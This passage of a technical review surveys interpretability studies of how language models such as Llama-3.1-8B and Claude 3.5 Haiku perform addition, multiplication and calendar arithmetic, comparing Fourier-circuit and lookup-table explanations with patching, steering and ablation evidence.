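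where r₁, r₂ and so on are the sums of the columns to the right, and then rounds Φ down to get the carry. For the first digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

If the estimate is slightly noisy, errors should occur mainly when Φ is close to a whole number. They do, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 fits the error rates with an R² of 0.80. With that much noise, the carry is almost never wrong when Φ = 1.51 but is wrong about a third of the time when Φ = 1.98. Wen and colleagues also pushed final-layer activations along a direction that should represent the carry. This changed the written digit, and a smaller push was enough when the activation was already near a boundary.

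This account resembles Zhou and colleagues' division of labour in combining an exact remainder, here the last digit of the column sum, with an approximate size. But it is not a Clock, and Wen and colleagues observe that 0 and 9, which would be neighbours on a clock face, lie far apart in the final layer. That is weak evidence against circles elsewhere in the model, because final-layer activations mainly reflect which token comes next. The study relies on probes and two-dimensional projections of the activations, and does not trace the circuit.

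*AI-rithmetic* (2026) also finds that carry errors in long additions tend to be local. In some models, assuming the same chance of failure at each difficult carry was enough to predict how many of these carries the model would get right before its first mistake. Carrying thus seems to be a separate source of error in long sums, and the two-digit experiments provide little evidence about it.

### Subtraction and multiplication

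Subtraction is a rotation in the opposite direction on a circle, so the helix should also work for subtraction. The patching results for a − 23 are consistent with this, but they cover only values of a from 23 up, so none of the answers are negative. Juan and colleagues found that the directions that control addition in Gemma also recover about 77% of the effect for subtraction, and vice versa, but their tests didn't include negative answers either.

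Models fail at subtraction when the answer is negative. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight pre-trained models that had not been instruction-tuned. On problems with negative answers, OLMo-2-13B was right 3.7% of the time, or 95.6% if the minus sign is ignored. It would typically answer 3 − 7 with 4.

The Clock would produce a different mistake. Rotating back seven places from 3 gives 6 on a circle of period 10 and 96 on a circle of period 100. To get 4, the model must also account for which number is larger. Probes on the final layer of three of the models distinguished positive from negative answers at least 99% of the time, so that information is present. After instruction tuning, OLMo-2-13B got 99.5% of answers right, including the sign, so the difficulty seems to lie more in writing the minus sign than in the arithmetic.

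Multiplication fits the helix less well. Multiplying a by b multiplies its angle by b, so no single rotation works for every a. Zhou and colleagues found waves of periods 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 in the output of a GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on multiplication, but any mechanism for promoting the right last digit would produce exactly these periods. The model's accuracy was only 74.6%. Štefánik and colleagues recovered nearly all sums from the final activations of a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters, but only about 80% of products.

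In Gemma 4 12B, Juan and colleagues could read the approximate size of a product from long waves before they could read its exact value. Swapping activations had weaker effects for products and their intermediate steps than for sums, and the directions involved changed from layer to layer. The model seems to refine a rough estimate, as GPT-2-XL does for addition, but without one stable representation of the result.

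Having waves available does not make multiplication easy to learn. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) finds Fourier structure over the ten digits in a small transformer that learned to multiply through a special training method. With standard fine-tuning, accuracy stayed at about 1%, even in a larger model with 12 layers. The paper describes the digits with waves of periods 10, 5 and 2, and notes that adding the remaining two frequencies makes the fit perfect. The full set of waves can fit any ten values perfectly, which is a reason to trust a Fourier fit only when it uses few waves and is supported by an intervention.

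Multiplication errors show signs of periodic features in some models but not in others. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. A reliable feature of period 2 alongside less reliable features of other periods would explain this. The rate was 69.5% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and at chance in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Those last two models also got far fewer products right, so they may have been guessing. Wen and colleagues' account of carry errors predicted the error rates on these products worse than a constant would have. Bolton and colleagues looked only at the models' answers, and propose patching to test whether Qwen computes with a feature of period 2.

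## Do language models use modular arithmetic for months, weekdays and hours?

Unlike ordinary sums, questions about the calendar and the clock involve addition that wraps around, so they can test the small-network algorithm on the kind of task for which networks learn it. To find the month six months after August, a model has to add 6 and 8 modulo 12. Weekdays need addition modulo 7, and hours need addition modulo 24.

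The small networks suggest how a language model might do modular arithmetic. It would use waves whose periods are the modulus divided by a whole number, which for months means 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2. Since 14 and 2 are the same point on all of these waves, the model would reach February in one step, without ever representing the sum 14 as distinct from it.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles that seemed to fit this prediction. They used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, each with tens of thousands of dictionary directions, and grouped the directions that were similar. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results in two dimensions. In GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group's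 plot, the months in another's, and the years of the twentieth century in a third's. Mistral had circles for days and months, with "winter" between December and January.

To test whether models use their circular representations of weekdays and months, researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral answered 125 month questions and 31 weekday questions correctly. GPT-2 also has the circular representations, but it got only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions right, about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral and Llama did no better than guessing on explicit modular sums such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

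Engels and colleagues then changed the day or month inside the two larger models. For weekdays numbered x = 0 to 6, they fitted a linear probe from the activation at the day's token to the point

(cos(2πx/7), sin(2πx/7))

To make the model treat Monday as Friday, the researchers moved the activation's point on the weekday circle to Friday's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Friday prompt. In Mistral, they also moved the point inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

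They took Mistral's activations at the last token in layer 25 and subtracted everything that depended on the starting day alone or on the number of days alone. What was left also formed a clear circle, ordered by the answer. They suggested that the model might be producing the answer with a trigonometric algorithm such as the Clock or the Pizza.

The interventions change which day the model starts from. Any algorithm that uses the starting day would respond in the same way, including one that first converts the day to an ordinary number, so the interventions do not show that the model uses modular arithmetic. The circular representation of the answer is more suggestive, but it could form after the model has worked out the answer by other means.

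### A ring or seven points?

Engels and colleagues also noticed that "very late on Monday" moved Monday's point in Mistral towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found a similar but small shift in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a weekday's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the point about as far.

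The shift also had almost no effect on the time of day the model predicted. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday halfway to its neighbour on the ring, which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the ring at a constant speed in layer 2, the model's output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported that distances along such a curve match distances in behaviour. Gupta and colleagues found smooth changes only in late layers, where the activation is already close to the output, and concluded that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle.

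A model could still use rotation if its states are separate, since small networks receive only whole numbers and the Clock algorithm needs no points in between. But finding separate states makes the circular shape weaker evidence for rotation, because seven labels could lie on a circle due to how often weekdays appear together in text.

### Where Llama combines the month and the offset

Feucht and colleagues tested the algorithm directly in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model about every starting month, weekday and hour, with offsets of up to two full cycles. The table shows its accuracy, split by whether the sum goes past the end of the cycle.

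| Task | All questions | No wrapping | Wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |

With offsets of at most one cycle, accuracy was 82% for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. Feucht and colleagues point out that a rotation has no start or end, so four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. But their figures imply that, for months with offsets of up to twelve, accuracy was 100% when the answer fell in the same year and about 67% when it wrapped past December, so long offsets alone do not explain the gap.

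Accuracy alone is weak evidence against rotation, because it depends heavily on the model and the prompt. More than half of Engels and colleagues' month questions wrap around past December, and Llama 3 8B missed only one of them. When Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B what month a pregnant woman would give birth, it was right only 19% of the time.

Their main evidence comes from patching. They used an optimiser to find a small subspace for each piece of information, such as the starting month, and patched only that subspace. The offset reaches the last token at about layer 15, and the starting month arrives over the next few layers.

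The MLP in layer 18 then combines the starting month and the offset. Just before this MLP, copying eight dimensions replaced the starting month in 93.4% of cases, and copying another eight replaced the offset in 97.5%. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but copying eight dimensions replaced the answer in 85.2% of cases. The same MLP combines the inputs for weekdays, hours and plain sums, although the two inputs are harder to separate for plain sums.

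If the model rotated around the twelve-month circle, that circle should be present at the last token in layer 18. Probes found the starting month's circle at the month's own token, but they did not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model combines the inputs. The circle that Engels and colleagues saw in layer 25 of Mistral could also be a late product of the computation.

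### Moving a sum from one question to another

If Llama computes 14 before converting it to February, the state after layer 18 should represent the same thing in a question about months as in a plain sum. Feucht and colleagues tested this in both directions.

Researchers first copied a language model's internal state from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer February, the second month, which matches 14 modulo 12. It converted copied sums to the right month about as often as it answered ordinary month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, the success rate at layer 18 was at least 40%.

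Copying the state from month questions into unrelated sums made the model give the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The extra 100 fits the periods that Feucht and colleagues found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100), because numbers that differ by 100, such as 14 and 114, have the same position on every circle.

The second test is the strongest evidence against modular addition. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so a network that added modulo 12 would represent them identically. But patching in the state from each sum made Llama answer with that sum, 3 or 15. The copied state never made the model more likely to name a month, so it seems to represent a number at this stage.

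Patching also revealed the correct sum in 63% of the month questions that Llama got wrong. In these cases, Llama had added correctly, and the mistake seemed to come from converting the sum to a month. For example, the sum for twenty months after October is 10 + 20 = 30, which converts to June.

### Steering with probes trained on plain sums

Patching shows that the state contains a number, but not that the circles carry it. To test the circles, Feucht and colleagues took probes trained only on prompts of the form "a+b=" and used them to change the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. For each period T, let r be the distance of the activation's point from the centre of the circle. They moved the point to

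10r × (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

where n is the sum they wanted the model to use. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. With n = 6, the model should answer June.

On average, the model's answers followed the chosen sum in all three tasks, but they did so much less reliably for individual prompts. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January".

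The factor of 10 is a serious weakness because it puts the activation far outside its normal range. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, repeated the experiment independently and found that a factor of 5 works better, raising the success rate from 45% to 65% for weekdays and from 66% to 79% for months. This result supports the role of the circles, but a factor of 5 is still far from their natural strength.

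Yudin also tried removing the circles from layer 18 by deleting all twelve probe directions, two for each period. Accuracy fell only from 69% to 67% for weekdays and from 66% to 62% for months. New probes could still find further Fourier directions until about 36 dimensions had been removed. Llama therefore seems to store the same information several times.

It is unclear how much the model depends on any one copy. In another experiment, Yudin fitted new probes in each layer and found that removing their twelve directions in layer 18, 19 or 20 lowered weekday accuracy from 69% to about 25%. Yudin does not explain why the two results for layer 18 differ so much. Even after removing such directions from all of layers 15 to 22, accuracy was 29% for weekdays and 44% for months, compared with 14% and 8% by chance. Some of the computation must therefore use other periods, other layers or something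 other than Fourier features.

### How 28 neurons add up to an angle

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. They measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the directions that carry the sum, and kept the 28 neurons (about 0.2% of the MLP) above a threshold they chose by eye. When they searched separately for months, weekdays and hours, they found only neurons from this set, except for one additional neuron for hours.

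The table shows the effect of switching off these 28 neurons, or all the other neurons in the same MLP. For the cyclic tasks, it covers offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons off | All others in the MLP off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

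The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to these tasks, but they do not add by themselves, since the attention heads and the MLPs in all other layers were still running. Most of the additional errors in plain addition occurred with large numbers, so the set probably omits some neurons with long periods.

Each neuron's activation rises and falls with the sum at one of the six periods, and its output vector lies mainly in the plane of the circle with that period. The activation scales this vector, and reverses it when the activation is negative. Adding the scaled vectors of all the neurons with the same period gives a point whose angle represents the sum.

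An idealised example shows how this can work. Let w = 2π/T, and suppose four neurons have the following activations and arrows:

| Activation | Arrow |
|---|---|
| cos(wa) cos(wb) | (1, 0) |
| sin(wa) sin(wb) | (−1, 0) |
| sin(wa) cos(wb) | (0, 1) |
| cos(wa) sin(wb) | (0, 1) |

The four scaled arrows add up to (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))), by the identities behind the Clock algorithm. For four hours after 18:00 and a period of 5, the activations are −0.25, 0.56, −0.18 and 0.77. The arrows add up to (−0.81, 0.59), which is at 144 degrees, the position of 2 on the circle. This is the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. On the circles with periods 10 and 20, the same sum is at 72 and 36 degrees.

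Llama's gated neurons are well suited to computing such products because each one multiplies two weighted sums. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting hour and the other on the offset. In one neuron with period 5, for example, the first sum is active when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the offset leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. The real neurons do not exactly match the four in the example, and their arrows point in various directions. For the questions that Feucht and colleagues plotted, the arrows for each period still added up to roughly the correct angle.

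Short periods help the model separate the correct month from its neighbours, which are close to it on the circles with longer periods. Two of the neurons have period 2 and distinguish odd sums from even ones. Without them, some of the probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours.

### How the prediction fared

Llama represents numbers on several circles, combines two inputs by multiplication and divides the work among groups of neurons by period, as the small-network results would suggest. However, those results would also wrongly suggest that Llama uses the same periods as the small networks and goes straight to the answer.

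Period 2 fits both accounts because it divides both 10 and 12, but periods 5 and 10 are useless for addition modulo 12. A sum of 2 and a sum of 14 both mean February, yet they are 72 degrees apart on a circle of period 10. Llama needs a second step, absent from the Clock algorithm, to convert the sum into a month.

Engels and colleagues' interventions still support the idea that the model can use the circle at the month's token to identify the month. But the addition itself doesn't use the twelve-month circle, at least in Llama-3.1-8B.

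A plausible reason is that the same parts can serve several tasks. Goodfire suggests that a limited number of parameters favours such reuse. Yudin adds that learning arithmetic with an arbitrary modulus does little to help a model predict web text. Yudin trained a small transformer to divide modulo 97, then gave the same task to Llama, which got 3% of the answers right. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama was also poor at explicit addition modulo 7, 12 and 24, but did better when the same sums were about weekdays, months or hours.

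Further training on months does not seem to replace base 10 either. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on offsets of up to 95 months, and it answered 36.3% of the questions correctly. They then trained a small set of additional weights on questions with sums up to 24, rewarding only correct months, and accuracy on the full set rose to 71.9%. In layer 18, the R² of the fit to the model's existing circles with base-10 periods rose by an average of 0.23, compared with only about 0.04 for other periods.

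### From 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the later layers convert the sum 14 to February. The model often computed the correct sum but still gave a wrong answer, which suggests that it often fails at this conversion. But Todd and colleagues found that training the MLP of a single early layer, up to about layer 14, fixed most errors, while training the MLP of a later layer barely helped. If the later layers were converting correct sums badly, training them should have helped more.

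Perhaps the later layers can convert a sum if it reaches them in a clean enough form, but Todd and colleagues' other experiments give this idea mixed support. They trained the model only to place the starting month and the offset more accurately on circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, without showing it a correct answer. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly more than with ordinary training. When they copied just the improved circles into the original model, accuracy was only 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions that had changed most. The training must therefore have changed something important outside the circles it targeted.

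Feucht and colleagues steered weekdays with periods 2, 5 and 10 only, which cannot distinguish a sum of 4 from a sum of 14. These sums lead to different weekdays, so the model must also use something else. Feucht and colleagues also say that they do not understand how Llama numbers the weekdays. Patching worked best if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Switching off the 28 neurons still clearly harms the model's answers.

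All of this detailed evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, answering questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards, such as "what month is four months before July?", or questions about how far apart two months are. Yudin found preliminary signs of only part of the mechanism in Qwen-2.5-7B, with strong probes for periods 2 and 100 but not for the others. Engels and colleagues suggested a Clock or a Pizza after finding the circle of answers in Mistral 7B, which may still use a different method from Llama's.

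## Is arithmetic in a language model a Fourier circuit or a set of lookup tables?

The Clock algorithm is a single procedure that works the same way for every pair of numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models have no such procedure. In their account, a model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large number of neurons that each apply a simple rule, such as raising the scores of the numbers from 150 to 180 whenever the answer lies in that range. Each rule adds a little to the correct answer's score, and together they make it the highest.

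They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark found number helices in the last two and argued that those models use the Clock algorithm, so differences between models cannot explain the whole disagreement.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues used prompts such as "226-68=", with both numbers between 0 and 300 and an answer that fits in one token. Both Llama models got 97% of the additions right, but Pythia-6.9B got only 30% and GPT-J 23%. To find the neurons involved, the researchers used only prompts each model answered correctly.

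They ranked neurons by patching them one at a time at the last token. In Llama3-8B, the top 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer, were enough to compute the answers when the other neurons in those layers were fixed at their average activity. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. By looking at when these neurons were active, Nikankin and colleagues identified five types of rule:

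| Type of rule | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An input or the answer lies in an interval | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | An input or the answer has a certain remainder | The first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Pattern | The digits of an input or the answer fit a template | The tens digit of the answer is 6 |
| Identical operands | The two inputs are equal | 68 − 68, which promotes 0 |
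| Multi-result | The answer to a division is one of a few values | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

An algorithm then matched neurons to rules. For a rule satisfied by k prompts, it took the k prompts on which a neuron was most active and counted a match if at least 60% of them satisfied the rule. For rules about the answer, it first multiplied the neuron's activation by how strongly the neuron's output vector promoted the correct answer. A neuron could match several rules, and 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one.

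To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that matched a given rule. Accuracy on prompts that satisfied the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other prompts. They also switched off, for each prompt, neurons that matched any of the rules it satisfied. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, even at the earliest training checkpoint where the model was good at arithmetic.

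The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. If a model failed because it had too few rules for some prompts, fewer neurons should match the prompts it got wrong. In Llama3-8B, more neurons matched them on average. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on those prompts, but this adds little to the fact that the model got them wrong.

### When a wave counts as a rule

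The matching test cannot distinguish a neuron that follows a rule from one that follows a wave. Suppose a neuron's activation follows cos(2π(a−2)/5), a wave of period 5. The activation is 1 when a leaves remainder 2 on division by 5, 0.31 when the remainder is 1 or 3, and −0.81 when it is 0 or 4. The most active fifth of the prompts are exactly those with remainder 2, so this pure Fourier neuron gets a perfect score for matching a modulo rule. A wave longer than the whole range of answers can match a range rule in the same way.

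The ablations have a similar problem, because switching off this neuron would remove its largest contribution on prompts that satisfy the rule. The ablations show that the neurons matter and on which prompts they matter most, but not whether each neuron applies a separate rule or many neurons together represent an angle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, but see them as only part of a more complex mechanism.

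A follow-up study suggests that the neurons are more stable than their labels. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared plain sums, Python code and word problems in three Llama 3 models, and found that the three formats shared many of their most important neurons. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in code or words but failed on the plain version, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

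The repair may have only copied an answer that the successful run had already computed, so it is better evidence of where the model holds the answer than of how the model computes it. When Naganna and colleagues applied the matching algorithm separately to each format, only 54% of the shared addition neurons got exactly the same types of rule in all three. The average over the four operations was 31%, although the sets of labels overlapped much more than expected by chance. We would expect these results if the labels are rough descriptions of more complicated neurons.

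### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers reached a similar picture with a dictionary instead of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They then traced the features that led from "calc: 36+59=" to "95":

1. At the two numbers, features represent the last digit, the exact number and the approximate size.
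2. At "=", features respond to one number at a time. One is active when the model has to add something ending in 9, and another when it has to add something near 57.
3. Lookup-table features combine the two numbers. One responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, written _6 + _9. Another responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60.
4. Sum features respond to a property of the result. The _6 + _9 feature activates one for sums ending in 5, and the low-precision lookup feature activates one for sums near 92.
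5. Together, these activate a feature for sums ending in 95 and promote the answer "95".

The rough estimate only needs to be accurate to within about 5. An estimate of 92, for example, is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, the next closest number that ends in 5. Zhou and colleagues found a similar division between size and remainders in GPT-2-XL.

Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 addition prompts in which both numbers are between 0 and 99, with one number on each axis. A feature for sums ending in 5 appears as diagonal stripes, and the _6 + _9 feature as a grid of evenly spaced points. For these prompts, the plot describes the feature completely, much as a table of all inputs does for a small network.

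Most connections between features that were active on at least ten of these prompts made sense. Features for single numbers fed lookup-table features, which fed sum features. Almost no feature represented the full answer until the last few layers. An 18-layer research model had the same families of features, but in a less precise form.

When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the features behind the answer "95" in this conversation and found the same parallel paths as before. The model's explanation matches the method taught in schools, which it presumably learned to describe from its training text.

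### Changing the features

Ameisen and colleagues tested the account by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for the last digit of either number also suppressed the later last-digit features, including _6 + _9, but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

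The specific wrong answers are harder to interpret. With the features for 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. With the features for 9 suppressed, the same pattern would have given 92, as if both numbers ended in 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these numbers. Suppressing the _6 + _9 features spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers, which is consistent with the model keeping its estimate of the sum's size but losing the last digit.

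Lindsey and colleagues found that the _6 + _9 feature was active in text with no explicit sums. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 would last about 39 minutes and so end at minute 45. Another was a financial table, where a cost of $26,880 grew by about $9,000.

The most elaborate example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Five features from the ordinary addition circuit were active, together with features for the journal's founding date. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for _6 + _9 with the one for _9 + _9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than suppressing a feature would give, because they could use the lookup table to predict the exact wrong answer in advance.

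The model can use the result of a lookup as an intermediate step rather than as the answer. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9", but other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to get to 27.

Feucht and colleagues found similar reuse in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same 28 neurons for plain sums and for sums involving months. A shared addition mechanism is therefore compatible with either a Fourier circuit or a set of lookup tables.

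### Why the dictionary contains a table

Lookup-table features are partly a consequence of how a transcoder works. Each feature takes a weighted sum of its inputs and is active if the result exceeds a threshold. If the inputs describe a and b separately, the weighted sum has the form f(a) + g(b). Now suppose that a feature should be active whenever the two numbers add up to 5. It must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This is impossible, because

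[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. The dictionary therefore needs an intermediate step between the separate numbers and their sum, which the lookup-table features provide.

The constraint applies to the dictionary whatever the underlying model does, but it does not apply to gated neurons like Llama's, which multiply two weighted sums. A transcoder trained on such a model could therefore need intermediate features that the model does not use. The sparsity penalty also favours lookup-table features, because only a few of them are active on any one prompt, whereas a feature that followed a wave would be active on about half of all prompts. Finding lookup-table features is thus weak evidence that the model uses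 a table, and most of the evidence has to come from the interventions.

### A digit rule is a sum of waves

For the last digit, the two descriptions can be translated into each other exactly. Write [n ends in 5] for a feature that is 1 if n ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. Then

[n ends in 5] = (1/10) Σₖ cos(2πk(n−5)/10), for k from 0 to 9

If n ends in 5, every angle is a whole number of turns, so all ten cosines are 1 and the sum is 10. For any other last digit, the cosines add up to 0. When n is a whole number, k and 10−k give the same wave, so the formula consists of a constant and waves of periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2.

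Language models have their clearest Fourier peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2. The table shows what is left of the rule if we keep only the waves with these periods and the constant term.

| Last digit of n | All periods | Only periods 10, 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 or 6 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 or 7 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 or 8 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 1 or 9 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct digit still has by far the highest score. A ReLU neuron that takes these three waves as input and subtracts 0.3 would be active only for numbers ending in 5, so it would look like a perfect digit rule even though its input consists only of waves.

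A weighted sum of ten features, one for each last digit, can also reproduce a wave of period 10, because the wave's value at each whole number depends only on the last digit. Probes for the last digit, such as Levy and Geva's, therefore cannot show whether a model uses waves or digit features.

The same holds for a complete addition table. Ten pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5, including 6 and 9, 7 and 8, and 0 and 5. Adding up the lookup-table features for all ten gives

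[a+b ends in 5] = (1/10) Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−5)/10)

The right-hand side has the same form as the Clock's score for a candidate answer in a small network. A complete table and a Clock that uses every frequency therefore give each last digit the same score, but compute it differently. The table needs an entry for each of the 100 pairs of digits, or 55 if order does not matter. With periods 10, 5 and 2, the Clock needs only nine products of sines and cosines, four each for periods 10 and 5 and one for period 2, and it uses the same nine for every pair.

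Ameisen and colleagues also see the accounts as related. They note that some of their features have activity plots similar to those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons, and describe the dictionary's paths as high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock method.

### What a few waves leave out

Ameisen and colleagues say that some features in Haiku's addition circuit cannot be described in Fourier terms. One promotes numbers that start with 9, and another promotes numbers that start with 95. Enough waves can technically reproduce any list of 1,000 values, but a description with hundreds of waves would explain nothing.

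The numbers below 1,000 that start with 9 are 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999. Each block is ten times longer than the last, so the blocks do not repeat at a fixed interval. This lack of a period is easy to miss in two-digit addition because the only two-digit sums that start with 9 are 90 to 99, which an approximate-size feature could cover. A third feature in Haiku promotes small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360, a set that also has no simple period.

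Some neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study are similar. The matching algorithm labels one neuron in Llama3-8B as a rule for subtractions whose answer is divisible by 8. The ten numbers its output vector promotes most, including 96, 192, 384 and 768, are all divisible by 16. Neither the label nor the usual periods of 2, 5 and 10 describes this neuron well. Rules about two identical inputs, or about a few unrelated answers to a division, are also hard to express with a few waves.

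Ameisen and colleagues suspect that some of their less important dictionary features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, are artefacts of periodic structure in the model's activations. If so, a short Fourier description would be better for that part of the model than a long list of features. The researchers do not claim that their features are the simplest way to divide up the computation.

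### Digits in Llama's later layers

Evidence from single neurons does not depend on a trained dictionary. Arora and colleagues gave instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B the same range of two-digit sums and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer. For each last digit, they looked for neurons whose contribution separated sums ending in that digit from all others.

They found such neurons for all ten digits. One neuron for sums ending in 5 had an average attribution score of 1.93% on those sums and 0.00% on all others. This is much sharper than a single wave of period 10, which is still at 81% of its peak one digit away. They also searched for neurons that respond to the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9, but found only one that separates odd from even sums and one that depends on whether the sum is divisible by 5. Neurons for the tens digit were common but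 noisier, and may track the approximate size of the sum instead.

This is evidence for digit rules, but it does not rule out separate waves. The digit neurons are in layers 19 to 31, whereas the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found are in layer 18. Many of the layer 18 neurons respond to a particular combination of the two inputs instead of to their sum, so a search for neurons that follow the sum could easily miss them. Llama may therefore add with waves in layer 18 and convert the result to digits in later layers, where it has to choose a token. Both descriptions would then be right about different parts of one model, but neither paper traces the connections between the two groups of neurons.

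*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds digits in a wide range of models. Changing the circuit for the ones digit changes only that digit of the answer. This supports the view that the models compute each digit separately, but changing only the short-period waves in a Fourier circuit would have the same effect.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would damage a small part of the mechanism and look at which sums go wrong. If the model uses lookup tables, the right damage should disrupt 6 + 9 and leave 7 + 8 intact, even though both sums end in 5. If it uses a Fourier circuit, each part corresponds to one period, so damaging a part should affect all pairs of digits in the same way. The kind of mistake should depend on which period is removed, as the next table shows for the three-wave version of the digit rule.

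| Period removed | Score of the correct digit | Highest score of a wrong digit | Distance of that wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 4 |

Without the period-5 wave, for example, a model's most likely wrong answers would be 93 and 97 when the correct answer is 95. Real models may give the waves different strengths, which would change the scores, but a researcher could measure those strengths first and still predict the mistakes.

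The experiment has to intervene on the model's own neurons. Removing a dictionary feature that is active only for 6 + 9 cannot affect 7 + 8, so that test would support the lookup-table explanation even if the model used a Fourier circuit. Llama-3.1-8B is a good model to test because researchers have found both periodic neurons and digit neurons in it.

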